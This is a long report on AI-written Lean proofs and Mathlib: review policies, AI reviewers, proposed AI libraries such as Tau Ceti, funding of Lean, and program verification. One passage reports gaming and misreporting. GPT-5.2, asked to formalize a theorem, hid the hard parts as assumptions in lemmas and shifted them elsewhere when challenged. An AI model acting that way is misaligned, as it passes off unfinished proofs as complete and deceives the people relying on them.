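Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but Lean Community's published rules require them to name the tools in their pull request and explain how they used them. They must also understand all the code and be able to vouch for it. The maintainers warn that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". They add that a pull request from someone who doesn't want to learn Lean takes them more effort than it is worth.

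The disclosure rule goes back to September 2025, when Rothgang (2025) argued in a *policy proposal* that AI and people make different mistakes, so reviewers who know where code came from can look for the right ones. One user objected that everybody will soon use AI and that reviewers should judge only the code's quality, just as they don't ask whether a friend helped. Another warned that people would hide their use of AI if reviewers held it against them. Rust (2026), a programming language project, adopted its own policy in August after concluding that its members would probably never agree on when AI is acceptable.

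There seems to be no public count of AI-assisted pull requests to Mathlib, or of how many the maintainers accept. Lean Community reported just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025, well above the 1,500 that Baanen and colleagues gave for August. The blogger thequantummilkman thinks AI partly caused the rise, but could find no statistics and relies on maintainers' reports of more spam.

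One exchange in Buzzard's thread illustrates what reviewers dislike. A contributor had used Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, for a lemma about two polynomials of different degrees. The lower-degree polynomial can be larger only within a bounded range. For example, 100x exceeds x² only when x is between 0 and 100. Aristotle's 30-line proof worked this out for polynomials alone. Buzzard wanted the contributor to first prove the general fact, for any two functions where one grows more slowly than the other, and then deduce the lemma. Unlike Aristotle's proof, this would give other people something to reuse.

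Only an expert would notice this, and Mathlib is short of experts' time. Full human review keeps poor code out as long as reviewers can keep up with the queue.

### An AI reviewer

AI could do some of the reviewing. Joseph Myers pointed out in Buzzard's thread that people had already written detailed instructions for AI reviewers of the Linux kernel, and asked why Mathlib had nothing similar. Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*, replied that it did. Anyone can comment `@botbaki review` on a pull request, and an AI reviewer called botbaki posts its suggestions. People rate these with emoji or written comments, and a separate program uses this feedback to revise botbaki's instructions.

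Sébastien Gouëzel tried Botbaki on one pull request. It correctly flagged a misnamed lemma and a repeated command, but it also objected to an acceptable proof by the tactic `grind` and suggested rewriting a `simp` in a way that Mathlib discourages. Gouëzel thought the result was "quite nice" and worth developing.

A single test gives little information about accuracy. Gouëzel could dismiss the bad suggestions at once, but a newcomer might follow them and then have to undo the changes when a person reviewed the code. Botbaki can shorten a maintainer's review by catching routine mistakes first, but it can't merge pull requests, which still need a maintainer's approval.

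### The merely true proposal

In late 2025 Morrison and Commelin drafted plans for a library with no human review at all. They called it "merely true", because the only requirement for its contents was that Lean accepted them. They had not launched it by February 2026. thequantummilkman reprints the rules:

- Any person, laboratory or company can contribute AI-written Lean, but not anonymously.
- A program merges every contribution that compiles without `sorry` or new axioms.
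- Contributors may rewrite or delete each other's work.
- Whenever Mathlib moves to a new version of Lean, the organizers delete every file that no longer compiles. AI agents can then repair the files and put them back.

Floris van Doorn called the last rule the "most genius" one. He expected most AI-written files to break at every update, so developers would learn which kinds of proof last and have an incentive to build repair tools. He also expected checking the library to take few resources, since most contributions would be new files that nothing else depended on. But thequantummilkman worried that large parts of the library would regularly vanish, and preferred replacing broken proofs with `sorry`.

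Bad definitions are a more serious problem. Alex Meiburg predicted that the library would soon contain nonsense, that other AI systems would build on it, and that the errors would compound. Here is a toy example:

```lean
def IsOdd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + 1

theorem odd_add_odd (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsOdd m) (hn : IsOdd n) :
    IsOdd (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨i + j + 1, by omega⟩
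```

The definition should be `n = 2 * k + 1`. Without the 2, it covers every number except 0, so Lean accepts a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is odd. Both declarations would enter the library automatically. An agent that later searched for facts about odd numbers would find them and might rely on them.

Martin Dvořák proposed forbidding new public definitions, so that the library would contain only theorems about objects Mathlib already defines. The statements would then be far easier to trust. Jireh Loreaux replied that "you can't get too far with that", and Buzzard wanted an AI-written library precisely because Mathlib lacked definitions.

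### Buzzard's case for a badly written library

Buzzard observed that AI was solving Erdős problems in Lean but could not try problems in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures at the center of modern number theory, because nobody could yet state them in Lean. He was collecting formal statements of recent papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and was held up mainly by missing definitions. He guessed that 1,000 more definitions, perhaps fewer, would be enough to state the big new theorems in all areas of mathematics. Mathlib would need at least several years to add them, but he thought AI might do it in several months if nobody insisted on quality.

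Buzzard expected people to talk him out of this and wanted to hear their reasons. Some of the objections have held up better than others.

Buzzard assumed that AI proofs would be ten times as long as an expert's. Myers suspected that this factor would apply at several levels, because the agents would also write ten times as many lemmas as they needed and repeat whole pieces of theory with slight variations. A development with three levels would then be 1,000 times as long. Markus de Medeiros had seen something like this in the Lean port of Iris. One contributor's AI-written version was about ten times as long as the original, and the later stages, which built on earlier AI code, were much worse than the first.

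But Myers's formula is too pessimistic as a general rule. The median theorem in Mathlib depends on a chain of 15 references within its own area. If a similar chain in algebraic geometry multiplied the length by close to ten at each step, Axiom could not have fitted the Stacks Project into 16 million lines. The waste compounds when agents rebuild results instead of citing them, so the amount of waste depends on how well they search the library and organize their work.

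**Compile time.** Anne Baanen noted that Mathlib already needed ten powerful machines for its builds. Buzzard had seen AI-written files that raised Lean's limit on computing effort to enormous values. The Fermat proof supports this objection. According to Asher, it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, although it has only about five times as many lines.

**Duplicate and badly chosen definitions.** Shreyas Srinivas predicted that there would be many slightly different definitions of the same concept, and that users would waste time working out which to use. Alex Kontorovich passed on a reply from Christian Szegedy, who argues that if an AI system gets a definition wrong, later theorems will fail and it will go back and fix the definition, as people do. This is partly right, but a wrong definition can also make a false theorem easy to prove, as the toy definition of odd numbers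 above does, so an agent may work for a long time before any theorem fails.

Michael Rothgang said that finding the right definitions was the hardest part in differential geometry. Buzzard then tested a cheap version of Claude on defining connected reductive groups, a kind of symmetry group that the Langlands program depends on. Claude left out the condition that makes a group reductive. People find such definitions hard too. Buzzard recalled that he and his students needed three attempts to define schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry.

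AI has improved a lot since then. In the same thread, Asher joked that someone should autoformalize the Stacks Project, and Axiom released its version nine months later. So AI can probably now write usable definitions when a good reference work spells them out. It is less clear whether it can choose well when experts disagree about the best approach.

Chris Birkbeck worried that once a result existed in the AI library, nobody would bother to formalize it properly, and that anyone who did would get little credit because AI had "already done" it. Filippo Nuccio feared that people would slowly lose their shared knowledge of how to build a formal library. They learn this by struggling to meet Mathlib's standards, and he thought the knowledge would be hard to recover if they stopped.

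Patrick Massot rejected the premise of the discussion, asking why mathematicians would want AI to write Mathlib even if it could do so better than people. He thinks they study subjects like the Langlands program for the pleasure of understanding them and of building something together, and he counts 650 collaborators on Mathlib. Mirek Olšák replied that people still enjoy chess although computers have been better at it for over 25 years. Snir Broshi found the comparison weak because mathematicians can't make a solved problem unsolved again, whereas chess players can still choose human opponents.

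Terence Tao pointed out that something like a sloplib already existed. His Equational Theories Project had settled 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. The participants formalized about 600,000 of the answers in Lean, mostly with machine-generated proofs that offer little insight, and the rest follow from those. Tao sees a role for such collections in exploratory mathematics, alongside traditional research. But the project needed few new definitions because its 4,000 or so laws were simple equations, an advantage Buzzard's library would lack.

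### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti is the closest thing to Buzzard's library that anyone has built, but its standards are much higher. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating it. AI writes all the mathematics, and by October 2026 the library had over 3 million lines, more than Mathlib. People decide what it should cover. A contribution goes through these steps:

1. A mathematician writes a roadmap for a subject, such as reductive groups or partial differential equations, and other people review it.
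2. An AI agent picks a task. It is supposed to look for maintenance and reviewing first and to start new mathematics only afterwards.
3. The agent opens a pull request, which can add at most 3,000 lines and can't depend on another unmerged pull request.
4. Programs build the code, search for forbidden axioms and check the style.
5. An AI reviewer judges the change against written criteria, including correctness, reuse, generality and naming. It can approve the change, block it or request revisions.

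The people who run the project write the review criteria, in which they tell the reviewer to look for empty statements and for agents that keep "pushing around the lump in the carpet", meaning that they move the difficulty of a proof from one place to another. Srinivas had described an example in February. When he asked GPT-5.2 to formalize a well-known theorem about distributed computing, it assumed the hard parts in its lemmas. When he objected, it moved the assumptions to other lemmas or changed the definitions.

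Mathlib, the merely true proposal and Tau Ceti handle the same problems differently:

| | Mathlib | Merely true (proposed) | Tau Ceti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | People, sometimes with AI | Mostly AI | AI |
| Who approves it | A maintainer | Nobody, if it compiles | AI reviewers |
| Duplicate results | Reviewers try to prevent them | Allowed | AI reviewers try to prevent them |
| Code that breaks after an update | Maintainers see that someone repairs it | Deleted until an agent repairs it | Agents repair it before the update goes in |

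Tau Ceti's organizers have tried to answer several of the February objections. The library follows Mathlib's design decisions, which should limit incompatible definitions. People can claim a topic in its register so that agents leave it alone. The organizers also promise to avoid recent research and, if necessary, to delete material that interferes with a student's project.

Tau Ceti's organizers will not wait for people to formalize foundational material, however. Contrary to Birkbeck's worry, they argue that "getting there first" with a merely reusable version takes nothing away from someone who later writes a better one. They won't submit Tau Ceti's code to Mathlib, to avoid adding to its review queue, but Mathlib's contributors are free to rework and submit it.

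The main weakness is that similar AI models write and review the work, so they may miss the same mistakes. The organizers accept that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first and hope that errors will be found as the library grows. They also keep a public archive of the AI reviews on GitHub, under Tau Ceti's *TauCetiProject*. Outsiders could use it to find out how often the reviewers approve a wrong definition.

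Running the library also costs money. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code. The organizers have switched off automatic reviews for now, so someone has to start each review by hand. That person can use a personal Claude or Codex subscription for it. Eventually the organizers want the largest contributors to pay for everyone's reviews.

Smaller projects have made other choices. Lean Pool archives finished formalizations by people or AI, most of them independent of each other. Their independence avoids arguments over shared definitions but makes the results harder to combine. AINTLIB, a number theory library, relies on agents running on four Claude accounts. One coordinates the work, and the others clean up code, generalize it or break up long proofs.

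### Libraries built by companies

In Buzzard's thread, Bryan Wang predicted that AI companies would cooperate less well than Mathlib's volunteers and that each would end up with a private library. Axiom has at least made its formalization of the Stacks Project public. The company's agents translated the text, proved the results and combined them, and every declaration links to the passage it comes from. A mathematician who doubts a definition can therefore look up the original, which is harder in a library that agents have organized for themselves.

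Axiom Math says it designed the Stacks Project library so that other people can import its definitions and theorems into their own work. The company contrasts the library with its own classification of finite simple groups, which exists to prove one theorem.

The library benefits from following a single plan, but it depends on one company. New versions of Lean and Mathlib will keep breaking parts of its 16 million lines, and someone will have to pay for repairs. If Axiom lost interest, few volunteers could take over a library six times the size of Mathlib. If another company formalized a neighboring field with its own definition of a scheme, a mathematician who needed both libraries would first have to prove that the definitions agree.

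### Formalize everything, but how fast?

By the fall, people were arguing about whether to formalize all known mathematics. In an essay of September 28, Asher supports Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, on which universities, AI companies, philanthropists and governments would work together. Lichtman compares it to the Human Genome Project. Asher wants it to produce one public library with a single definition of each concept, a single proof of each theorem and a link from every formal statement to its informal source.

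Asher's best argument is that the background mathematics behind a proof should be formalized once, because it can take far more work than the proof itself. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is short, but it relies on class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. One Lean version, which assumed two results from that theory without proving them, needed about 33,000 lines. The version with no such assumptions needed 1.2 million, so about 97% of it was background. Other projects have also had to build their own background, mostly in forms that nobody else can use.

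Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take around 10 billion lines, about 770 times as many as the Fermat proof. One team of agents working at the speed of Anthropic's would need 23 years, and a dozen teams would need about two. The Fermat proof builds in five and a half hours on a 96-core machine. If build time grew in proportion to length, compiling the whole library once on that machine would take almost six months. Asher accepts that Lean would need much better infrastructure, including builds spread over many machines.

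On October 16, Avigad and colleagues gave a more cautious answer. The group includes Buzzard, who had asked the question in February, and Morrison and Commelin, who had drafted the merely true proposal. They too want to formalize all, or almost all, of mathematics, and they expect AI to do much of the work. But they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as fast as possible.

They argue that formalizing theorems nobody seriously doubted, such as Fermat's Last Theorem or the sphere-packing theorems, is valuable only if people can use the code, for example to generalize a result or connect it to another field. By this standard, they think Anthropic's Fermat code has little lasting value. They make an exception for new results such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where the Lean code gives people a reason to believe the theorem.

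They go further and say that a poor formalization is worse than none. It could remove the incentive to do good work and disrupt the habits research depends on, and a large failure would make it hard to try again. Their examples don't quite support this. The sphere-packing team threw away the AI-generated code and carried on, and Buzzard is still working on Fermat. But these projects had committed leaders before the AI versions appeared. A student choosing a thesis topic might well avoid a theorem that AI has already formalized badly, and nobody would notice that the student had avoided it.

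Asher doesn't defend poor code either. He says the Fermat proof would be difficult to build on. Both sides want a coherent, reusable library, so their disagreement is mostly about timing. If AI can clean up a bad library later with little effort, it makes sense to start now and accept some mess. If cleaning up takes more work than starting again, as it did for sphere packing, most of the early work will be wasted.

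### What evidence on reuse would settle it

There is a little evidence already. In November 2026, Lean's package directory listed nine packages that depend on Tau Ceti. One is the project's own roadmap, and three come from Lean's developers, including two versions of the same algebra software. The other five come from other people. They include a library on functions of several complex variables and SphereCeti, which is from the GitHub account that hosts the sphere-packing project. It is encouraging that people who discarded one company's AI-written code may be willing to build on Tau Ceti. But a package can count as dependent if it uses a single lemma, so the list doesn't show how much anyone relies on the library.

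A controlled comparison would be more informative. Researchers could choose recent theorems in algebraic geometry and give the same agents the same budget to formalize them, first with Mathlib alone and then with Axiom's library or Tau Ceti added. If the extra library removed most of the background work, as a good version of class field theory would have done for the unit distance proof, Asher's case for moving quickly would be much stronger. If the agents kept writing their own definitions, that would support Avigad and colleagues. The researchers would also have to check that the new statements were faithful, because agents could save a lot of work by using a wrong definition.

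Upkeep costs matter as much as the initial savings. After a year of monthly Lean releases, each library's managers could report how much they spent on repairs per million lines and whether that was rising. They could also report how much of Tau Ceti's material Mathlib's contributors had adopted and how much of that the contributors had to rewrite.

Discouragement is the hardest effect to measure, but Tau Ceti's register of claimed topics could help. If students stopped registering projects in fields the library had covered but kept registering them elsewhere, Birkbeck's worry would look justified.

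## Who pays for Lean and Mathlib

For Lean's first ten years, most of the money for Lean and Mathlib came indirectly, through the salaries of the people who built them. Microsoft paid de Moura while he developed Lean in its research division, and universities paid most of the mathematicians who built Mathlib alongside their teaching and research. Since 2023, donors have also supported two organizations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which hire people specifically to work on Lean and Mathlib.

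### The Lean FRO's funders

The Lean FRO is a focused research organization, a nonprofit whose scientists or engineers have a limited time to build something that many researchers need. It is legally part of Convergent Research, which designs and runs such organizations. When it opened in July 2023, the Lean FRO announced a five-year mission to move Lean toward self-sustainability, with support from Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin (Lean FRO, 2023). The amounts do not seem to be public.

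Much of the money pays for engineers. Lean FRO hired eleven people in its first year, and a slide in Breitner's October 2025 talk shows a team of about 20. In *The State of Lean* (2026), de Moura counts 12 releases in 2025 and about 4,000 pull requests to Lean's repository. The memory needed to open all of Mathlib fell from 6 GB to 3 GB. One release cut the work of building Mathlib by 9.7%, the largest improvement on de Moura's list, but most of that came from Jovan Gerbscheid, a contributor from outside Lean FRO.

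According to Lean FRO's *About*, de Moura leads the organization as chief architect while working for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. In July 2026, Amazon also began to fund the Lean FRO directly. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes Amazon executives Byron Cook and Shawn Bice, who call this the largest single donation in the organization's history. They gave no figure, but another donor had given $5 million a year earlier, so Amazon's donation must be larger than that.

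Amazon uses Lean to verify parts of its cloud services, including the language used to write rules that limit what AI agents may do. Cook and Bice say they want an outside organization to develop Lean because customers, auditors and regulators can trust a proof more easily if they can inspect the tools behind it.

### Gerko's $10 million

The earlier donor was Alex Gerko, founder and chief executive of the trading firm XTX Markets. In July 2025 he gave $5 million each to the Lean FRO and Mathlib. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the Lean FRO's money was for natural-language features and a better interface between formal and ordinary mathematics. Mathlib's was for broadening its coverage and adding features such as definitions useful for programming.

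The Lean FRO planned to spend its half on a three-year project with a team of five engineers. That comes to about $333,000 per engineer per year, which presumably covers overheads as well as salaries. The project pays for further work on Verso, a program first released in January 2024 that turns a single file of prose and Lean code into a PDF and an interactive web page. It also pays for the Workbench, which lets people use Lean in a browser without installing anything. In its latest roadmap, the Lean FRO still calls these tools prototypes, although people outside the organization are testing the Workbench. By February 2027, it wants to see published papers and teaching material written with the tools.

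Mathlib's half of the money went to founding the Mathlib Initiative, which opened in September 2025. Legally, it is a program of Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that sets up and manages projects for donors. When the community discussed the plan, Michael Rothgang said it was nice to get help with payroll, hiring and legal questions. Massot (2025, *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*) replied that such help was "100% required", because nobody in the community was competent to do that work or willing to learn.

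Johan Commelin directs the Initiative. Lean Community lists four other maintainers on the Initiative's staff: Adam Topaz and Oliver Nash as senior managers, Bryan Gin-ge Chen as a senior engineer and Anne Baanen as a mathematical research engineer. Gerko's gift therefore helps pay five of the people who can approve changes to Mathlib, though Commelin and Topaz also hold university posts.

The Mathlib Initiative's first goal for its opening year was to speed up review, and its second was to coordinate updates among the projects that depend on Mathlib. If one library needs this month's Mathlib and another needs last month's, nobody can build on both at once. The Initiative also planned better documentation and tools for extracting AI training data from Mathlib. AI companies will get the training data free and will probably benefit most from it.

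Rothgang, a postdoc, wrote about 90% of the dashboard that tracks Mathlib's review queue. Chen now maintains it, according to the University of Bonn's *mathlib contributions* page. In November 2025 Nash opened a public task list and promised that the Initiative would consider every request on it. The Initiative also helps incubate Tau Ceti.

It is harder to tell whether the Initiative met its target of answering 90% of review rounds within a week, because the quarterly results it promised do not seem to be public. Some pull requests had spent months in review by May, but that doesn't prove the Initiative was missing its target, since a pull request can go through several rounds.

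### The AI for Math Fund

XTX Markets is also the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy manages. They launched it in December 2024 with $9.2 million. The sum had grown to $18 million, for 29 projects, by September 2025, when Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) announced the first grants. In March 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced another $13.5 million, which brought the total to $31.5 million. Of the new money, $10.5 million was for a second round of grants and $3 million was for micro-grants and other ways to build up the field.

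Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund selects projects that are unlikely to happen without a grant and have the potential to advance the whole field. In practice this favors open-source tools and shared datasets, which benefit everyone but no single laboratory has much reason to pay for. The fund requires grantees to make all their code, data and research open-access. Grants in the second round range from $100,000 to $1 million and last one to two years.

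Applications for the second round closed on March 30, 2026, and decisions were due in August. No list of winners seems to be public yet. The average grant in the first round was about $620,000, so $10.5 million would pay for about 17 projects of that size.

One first-round grant funds work to link Mathlib to the L-functions and Modular Forms Database, a reference work for number theorists. The database contains over a billion statements, compared with roughly 100,000 results in Mathlib, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*. Formalizing all the database's statements in advance would be hopeless, so David Roe, Andrew Sutherland and Chris Birkbeck plan to make them available in Mathlib as claims that nobody has yet proved in Lean.

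An AI agent could then search the whole database for facts that might help with a proof, and someone would have to formalize only the few it used. For example, Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on the fact that a particular curve has only finitely many rational points. Computer algebra systems can verify this easily, but Sutherland says proving it by hand isn't realistic.

Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* describes the grant that supports Kevin Buzzard's dataset of formal statements from recent papers. That project led him to ask about a badly written AI library.

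At EPFL in Lausanne, Maryna Viazovska and her colleagues are building open-source tools that translate whole documents into Lean. Their approach relies on blueprints like the one Viazovska wrote for sphere packing. EPFL's *AI for Math* page has sections for the project's released software and papers. Companies have since formalized textbooks and reference works with private systems that mathematicians can't inspect or adapt.

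De Moura counts 14 first-round projects that feature Lean. If their grants were of average size, they received about $8.7 million, a little under half of the total. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* lists "Copilots for Isabelle" and "Leaning and Rocq'ing", which appears from its title to cover both Lean and Rocq. Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton have a grant that does not center on any proof assistant. They are working on algorithms that search for proofs of logical formulas and on Sidorenko's conjecture, an open problem in graph theory.

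The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes a more ambitious alternative, a project that aims to develop a new generation of proof assistants combining the flexibility of language models with strict logic. If these worked, they might eventually compete with Lean. The fund's donor therefore pays for some insurance against the field's dependence on one system, though $1 million won't buy anything comparable to Mathlib.

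### Government and university money

Governments support Lean mainly through research grants and academic salaries. In August 2025 the Lean community learned that the US National Science Foundation would fund the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM) at Carnegie Mellon University.

People from AI companies also advise ICARM. Its *Scientific Advisory Board* page lists Commelin alongside people from Axiom and Google DeepMind. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, serves with de Moura on a separate board that advises on strategy.

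The European Research Council chose a project on harmonic analysis and Lean for one of its 66 Synergy grants in 2025 (van Doorn 2025, in *Discussion*). Buzzard's work on Fermat's Last Theorem has a separate five-year grant of about £934,000, according to Asher.

The largest public contribution may be the time that university staff spend maintaining Mathlib, which appears in no announcement. In June 2026, 18 of Mathlib's 28 maintainers had academic jobs. If each spent one day a week on the library, their universities would in effect be paying for 3.6 full-time maintainers. Nobody seems to track how much time they actually spend.

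### Compared with venture capital

Investors have put far more money into companies that use Lean than donors are known to have given to Lean itself. Harmonic raised $120 million in its third large funding round in 2025, and Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026. The table compares the $320 million total with the donations whose size is public.

| Donations | Amount | Venture dollars per donated dollar |
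|---|---|---|
| Gerko's gift to Mathlib | $5 million | 64 |
| Gerko's gifts to Mathlib and the Lean FRO | $10 million | 32 |
| AI for Math Fund | $31.5 million | 10 |
| Gerko's gifts and the fund together | $41.5 million | 8 |

These ratios are rough. They leave out Amazon's donation and the foundations' support, which would bring the last ratio down. They also leave out Harmonic's earlier rounds of $75 million and $100 million, and the $27 million that Khosla Ventures put into Pramaana Labs, another company that uses Lean for verification.

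A start-up has to pay for computing and for researchers its rivals want to hire, while the Lean FRO maintains one piece of software. If each of the FRO's roughly 20 people cost as much as one of Gerko's five engineers, it would need under $7 million a year.

But by this comparison, supporting Lean properly would cost the companies little. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls Lean the "backbone" of the company's mission. The donation equals 0.25% of Harmonic's $120 million round and about 0.1% of its three rounds combined. If Harmonic and Axiom each gave 1% of the rounds counted in the table, the Lean FRO would receive $3.2 million, nearly half a year's costs on the estimate above.

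Each company has a reason to let others fund Lean, since its competitors benefit equally from any improvement to it. Harmonic has nevertheless made a public gift, which it described as the beginning of a partnership.

### Reliance on one donor

Gerko and his firm fund the Mathlib Initiative, the AI for Math Fund and much of the Lean FRO. The Mathlib Initiative lists him as its sponsor and names no others. If he stopped giving, the Initiative would have to find another funder or lay off its staff.

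He can afford to continue. Chmiel (2026) reports in *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025* that the firm's three main British companies made a combined profit of £1.71 billion that year. At that rate they earn $10 million in about a day and a half. XTX announced further support for Lean FRO in September 2026, according to Lean FRO. But he could still lose interest, which would affect several organizations at once.

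XTX also has business interests in AI. It uses machine learning to predict prices, and its news page links to an article whose headline describes the firm as "striking gold with Anthropic". That suggests it has profited from an investment in a company that now produces Lean proofs on a large scale. The announced purpose of Gerko's gifts was to advance the use of AI in mathematics. Nothing public suggests that he has tried to influence what Mathlib accepts.

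Amazon's donation makes the Lean FRO less dependent on Gerko, but it adds a funder that wants to verify software and already employs the organization's chief architect. De Moura responds that an independent nonprofit keeps the wider community of contributors growing, and that this growth is why Lean is useful to Amazon.

### Who sets the priorities

Funders can influence a project just by choosing which work to pay for and which to leave to volunteers. In 2025 the Lean FRO could hire five engineers to build better interfaces because Gerko had given money for that purpose. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, the FRO plans to put a lot of effort into AI agents. One tool, lean-beam, lets agents interact with Lean. The organization calls it strategically important because "customers have told us directly" that such tools should come with Lean.

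The same roadmap rules out work on a debugger, which users often request. The Lean FRO argues that AI agents are already good at finding bugs and that its compiler engineers have more valuable things to do. The argument may well be correct, but the decision suits people who use agents better than people who don't.

Mathematicians still gain a lot from the plan. The Lean FRO intends to speed up the search for algebraic structures that slows Mathlib's builds, and it is making independent proof checking easier for everyone. Companies and mathematicians both want these improvements. Their interests are more likely to diverge over changes that make Lean easier for beginners to read or learn, because AI companies gain little from them. Gerko has funded quite a lot of that work so far.

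Mathlib has a more formal safeguard. When the Initiative began, Commelin promised that the maintainers would keep the power to make decisions. In September 2025, Chris Hughes worried that outsiders might assume the Initiative ran the library, because it would be the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name.

The difference in available time matters more than the name. A paid maintainer can answer a proposal on the day it appears, while a professor may not read it until the weekend. Over several years, paid maintainers could end up making more of the decisions, even if nobody changes the rules. The paid staff were volunteers before the gift, so they probably share most of the community's values, but that may be less true of people the Initiative hires later.

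### After the five years

The Lean FRO's five-year term ends in the summer of 2028. The three-year interface project should end around the same time or a little later, so the organization may have to replace two sources of money at once. Lean FRO set a goal of becoming self-sustaining in its first roadmap. In its second, from 2024, it described a search for long-term funding and a possible move to a foundation modeled on those behind Linux and the programming language Rust.

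The Linux and Rust foundations collect membership fees from companies that depend on the software. A similar foundation for Lean would turn occasional gifts from companies such as Amazon and Harmonic into regular payments. This would spread the cost more fairly than the present arrangement, but the members with the most money might expect the most influence. The Lean FRO's current six-month roadmap lists no steps toward a foundation.

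The Mathlib Initiative has no comparable deadline. Nash said in the community's discussion that it could remain part of Renaissance Philanthropy indefinitely or become an independent nonprofit.

If funding ran out, Mathlib could survive more easily than Lean. Volunteers ran the library for eight years before the Initiative existed, and they could do so again, though contributors would wait longer for review. Lean's compiler and kernel need a smaller group of specialists who can respond quickly, as they did to the Collatz bug. Anyone may copy and maintain Lean's code under its open-source license, but a company that did so for its own needs might not keep its version compatible with Mathlib.

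De Moura has promised that 2026 will be the last year of significant changes to the language and its standard library. If the Lean FRO keeps this promise, volunteers will have fewer broken proofs to repair each month, and whoever funds Lean after 2028 will pay less to maintain it.

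## How Lean is used to verify software

Amazon funds the Lean FRO largely because it uses Lean on its own software. To verify a program, someone writes a formal statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and then proves that the program meets it. Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, the proof covers every input the specification allows.

Since Lean is also a programming language, people can write a program in Lean and prove theorems about it directly. Most existing software is in other languages, so a second approach is to translate the code into Lean and prove theorems about the translation. Amazon's engineers often choose a compromise that takes less work. They prove theorems about a simplified Lean model of their program, then test whether the real program behaves like the model.

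### Proving that a loop is correct

This program adds up a list of numbers. It is adapted from an example in the notes that Lean (2026) published for version 4.34.0:

```lean
def addAll (nums : List Nat) : StateM Nat Unit
    requires total => total = 0
    ensures _ total => total = nums.sum
  := do
  for n in nums invariant seen _ total => total = seen.sum do
    modify (· + n)
```

`StateM Nat` means the program can read and change one stored number, here called `total`. The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold before the program runs, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The last line adds the current number to the total.

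The list can have any length, so a proof cannot simply follow the loop to its end. It relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that `total` equals the sum of `seen`, the part of the list already processed. For the list 3, 5, 2, it holds at each point:

| Processed so far | `total` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
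| 3 | 3 |
| 3, 5 | 8 |
| 3, 5, 2 | 10 |

The tactic `vcgen` turns the program and its specification into verification conditions, which are ordinary mathematical statements. If someone proves all of them, the program meets its specification. In simplified form, this program has three:

```
Start:  total = 0          →  total = sum of the empty list
Step:   total = sum(seen)  →  total + n = sum(seen followed by n)
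End:    total = sum(nums)  →  total = sum(nums)
```

Without the precondition, `total` might start at 7, and nobody could prove the start condition. If the invariant were only that `total` is at least 0, the start and step conditions would be easy to prove, but the end condition would fail because many wrong totals are also at least 0.

The tactic finds these conditions by working backward. For `total` to be 10 after the program adds 2 to it, `total + 2` must be 10 beforehand. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* calls the least demanding requirement of this kind the weakest precondition. The tutorial covers `mvcgen`, an older tactic for specifications written as separate theorems. In its example of a similar summing function, the user supplies only the invariant, and the tactic `grind` proves all three conditions.

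Lean usually cannot work out the invariant, so the user must supply it. For `while` loops, which Lean has been able to verify since June 2026, the user must also supply a quantity that shrinks on every pass, to show that the loop ends. In September, Lean still marked the `requires` and `ensures` syntax as experimental.

Long programs have been a problem for this method in both Lean and Rocq. A June talk from Lean (2026) describes a test by Andres Erbsen of Google. His program copies a number b into a, then repeatedly doubles a and subtracts b. Each repetition leaves a unchanged, since 2b − b = b, but the time Lean's ordinary tactics needed grew faster than the number of repetitions. The Lean FRO built a new framework, SymM, whose running time grew in proportion to the program's length, up to 1,000 repetitions.

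### A compression library written by AI

The best-known AI-written program with proofs in Lean is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO began it on February 19, 2026, as an experiment with Claude. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (Liang, 2026) reports that by April 22, Claude had worked through about 660 sessions and the project had merged about 653 pull requests.

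De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how the work went. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then stated and proved the library's main properties, and afterwards began a faster version that it would prove equivalent to the readable one. With shortened names, the main theorem was:

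```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
  decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

If you compress any data smaller than a gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), at any compression level, and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. De Moura explains that Claude chose the size limit because it was enough to finish the proof, and that the limit has nothing to do with compression. In a later version, the caller sets the limit.

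This is a strong guarantee, but it does not show that the output is smaller than the input or that other programs can read it. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem if the decompressor also did nothing. The tests are still needed to check compatibility with zlib.

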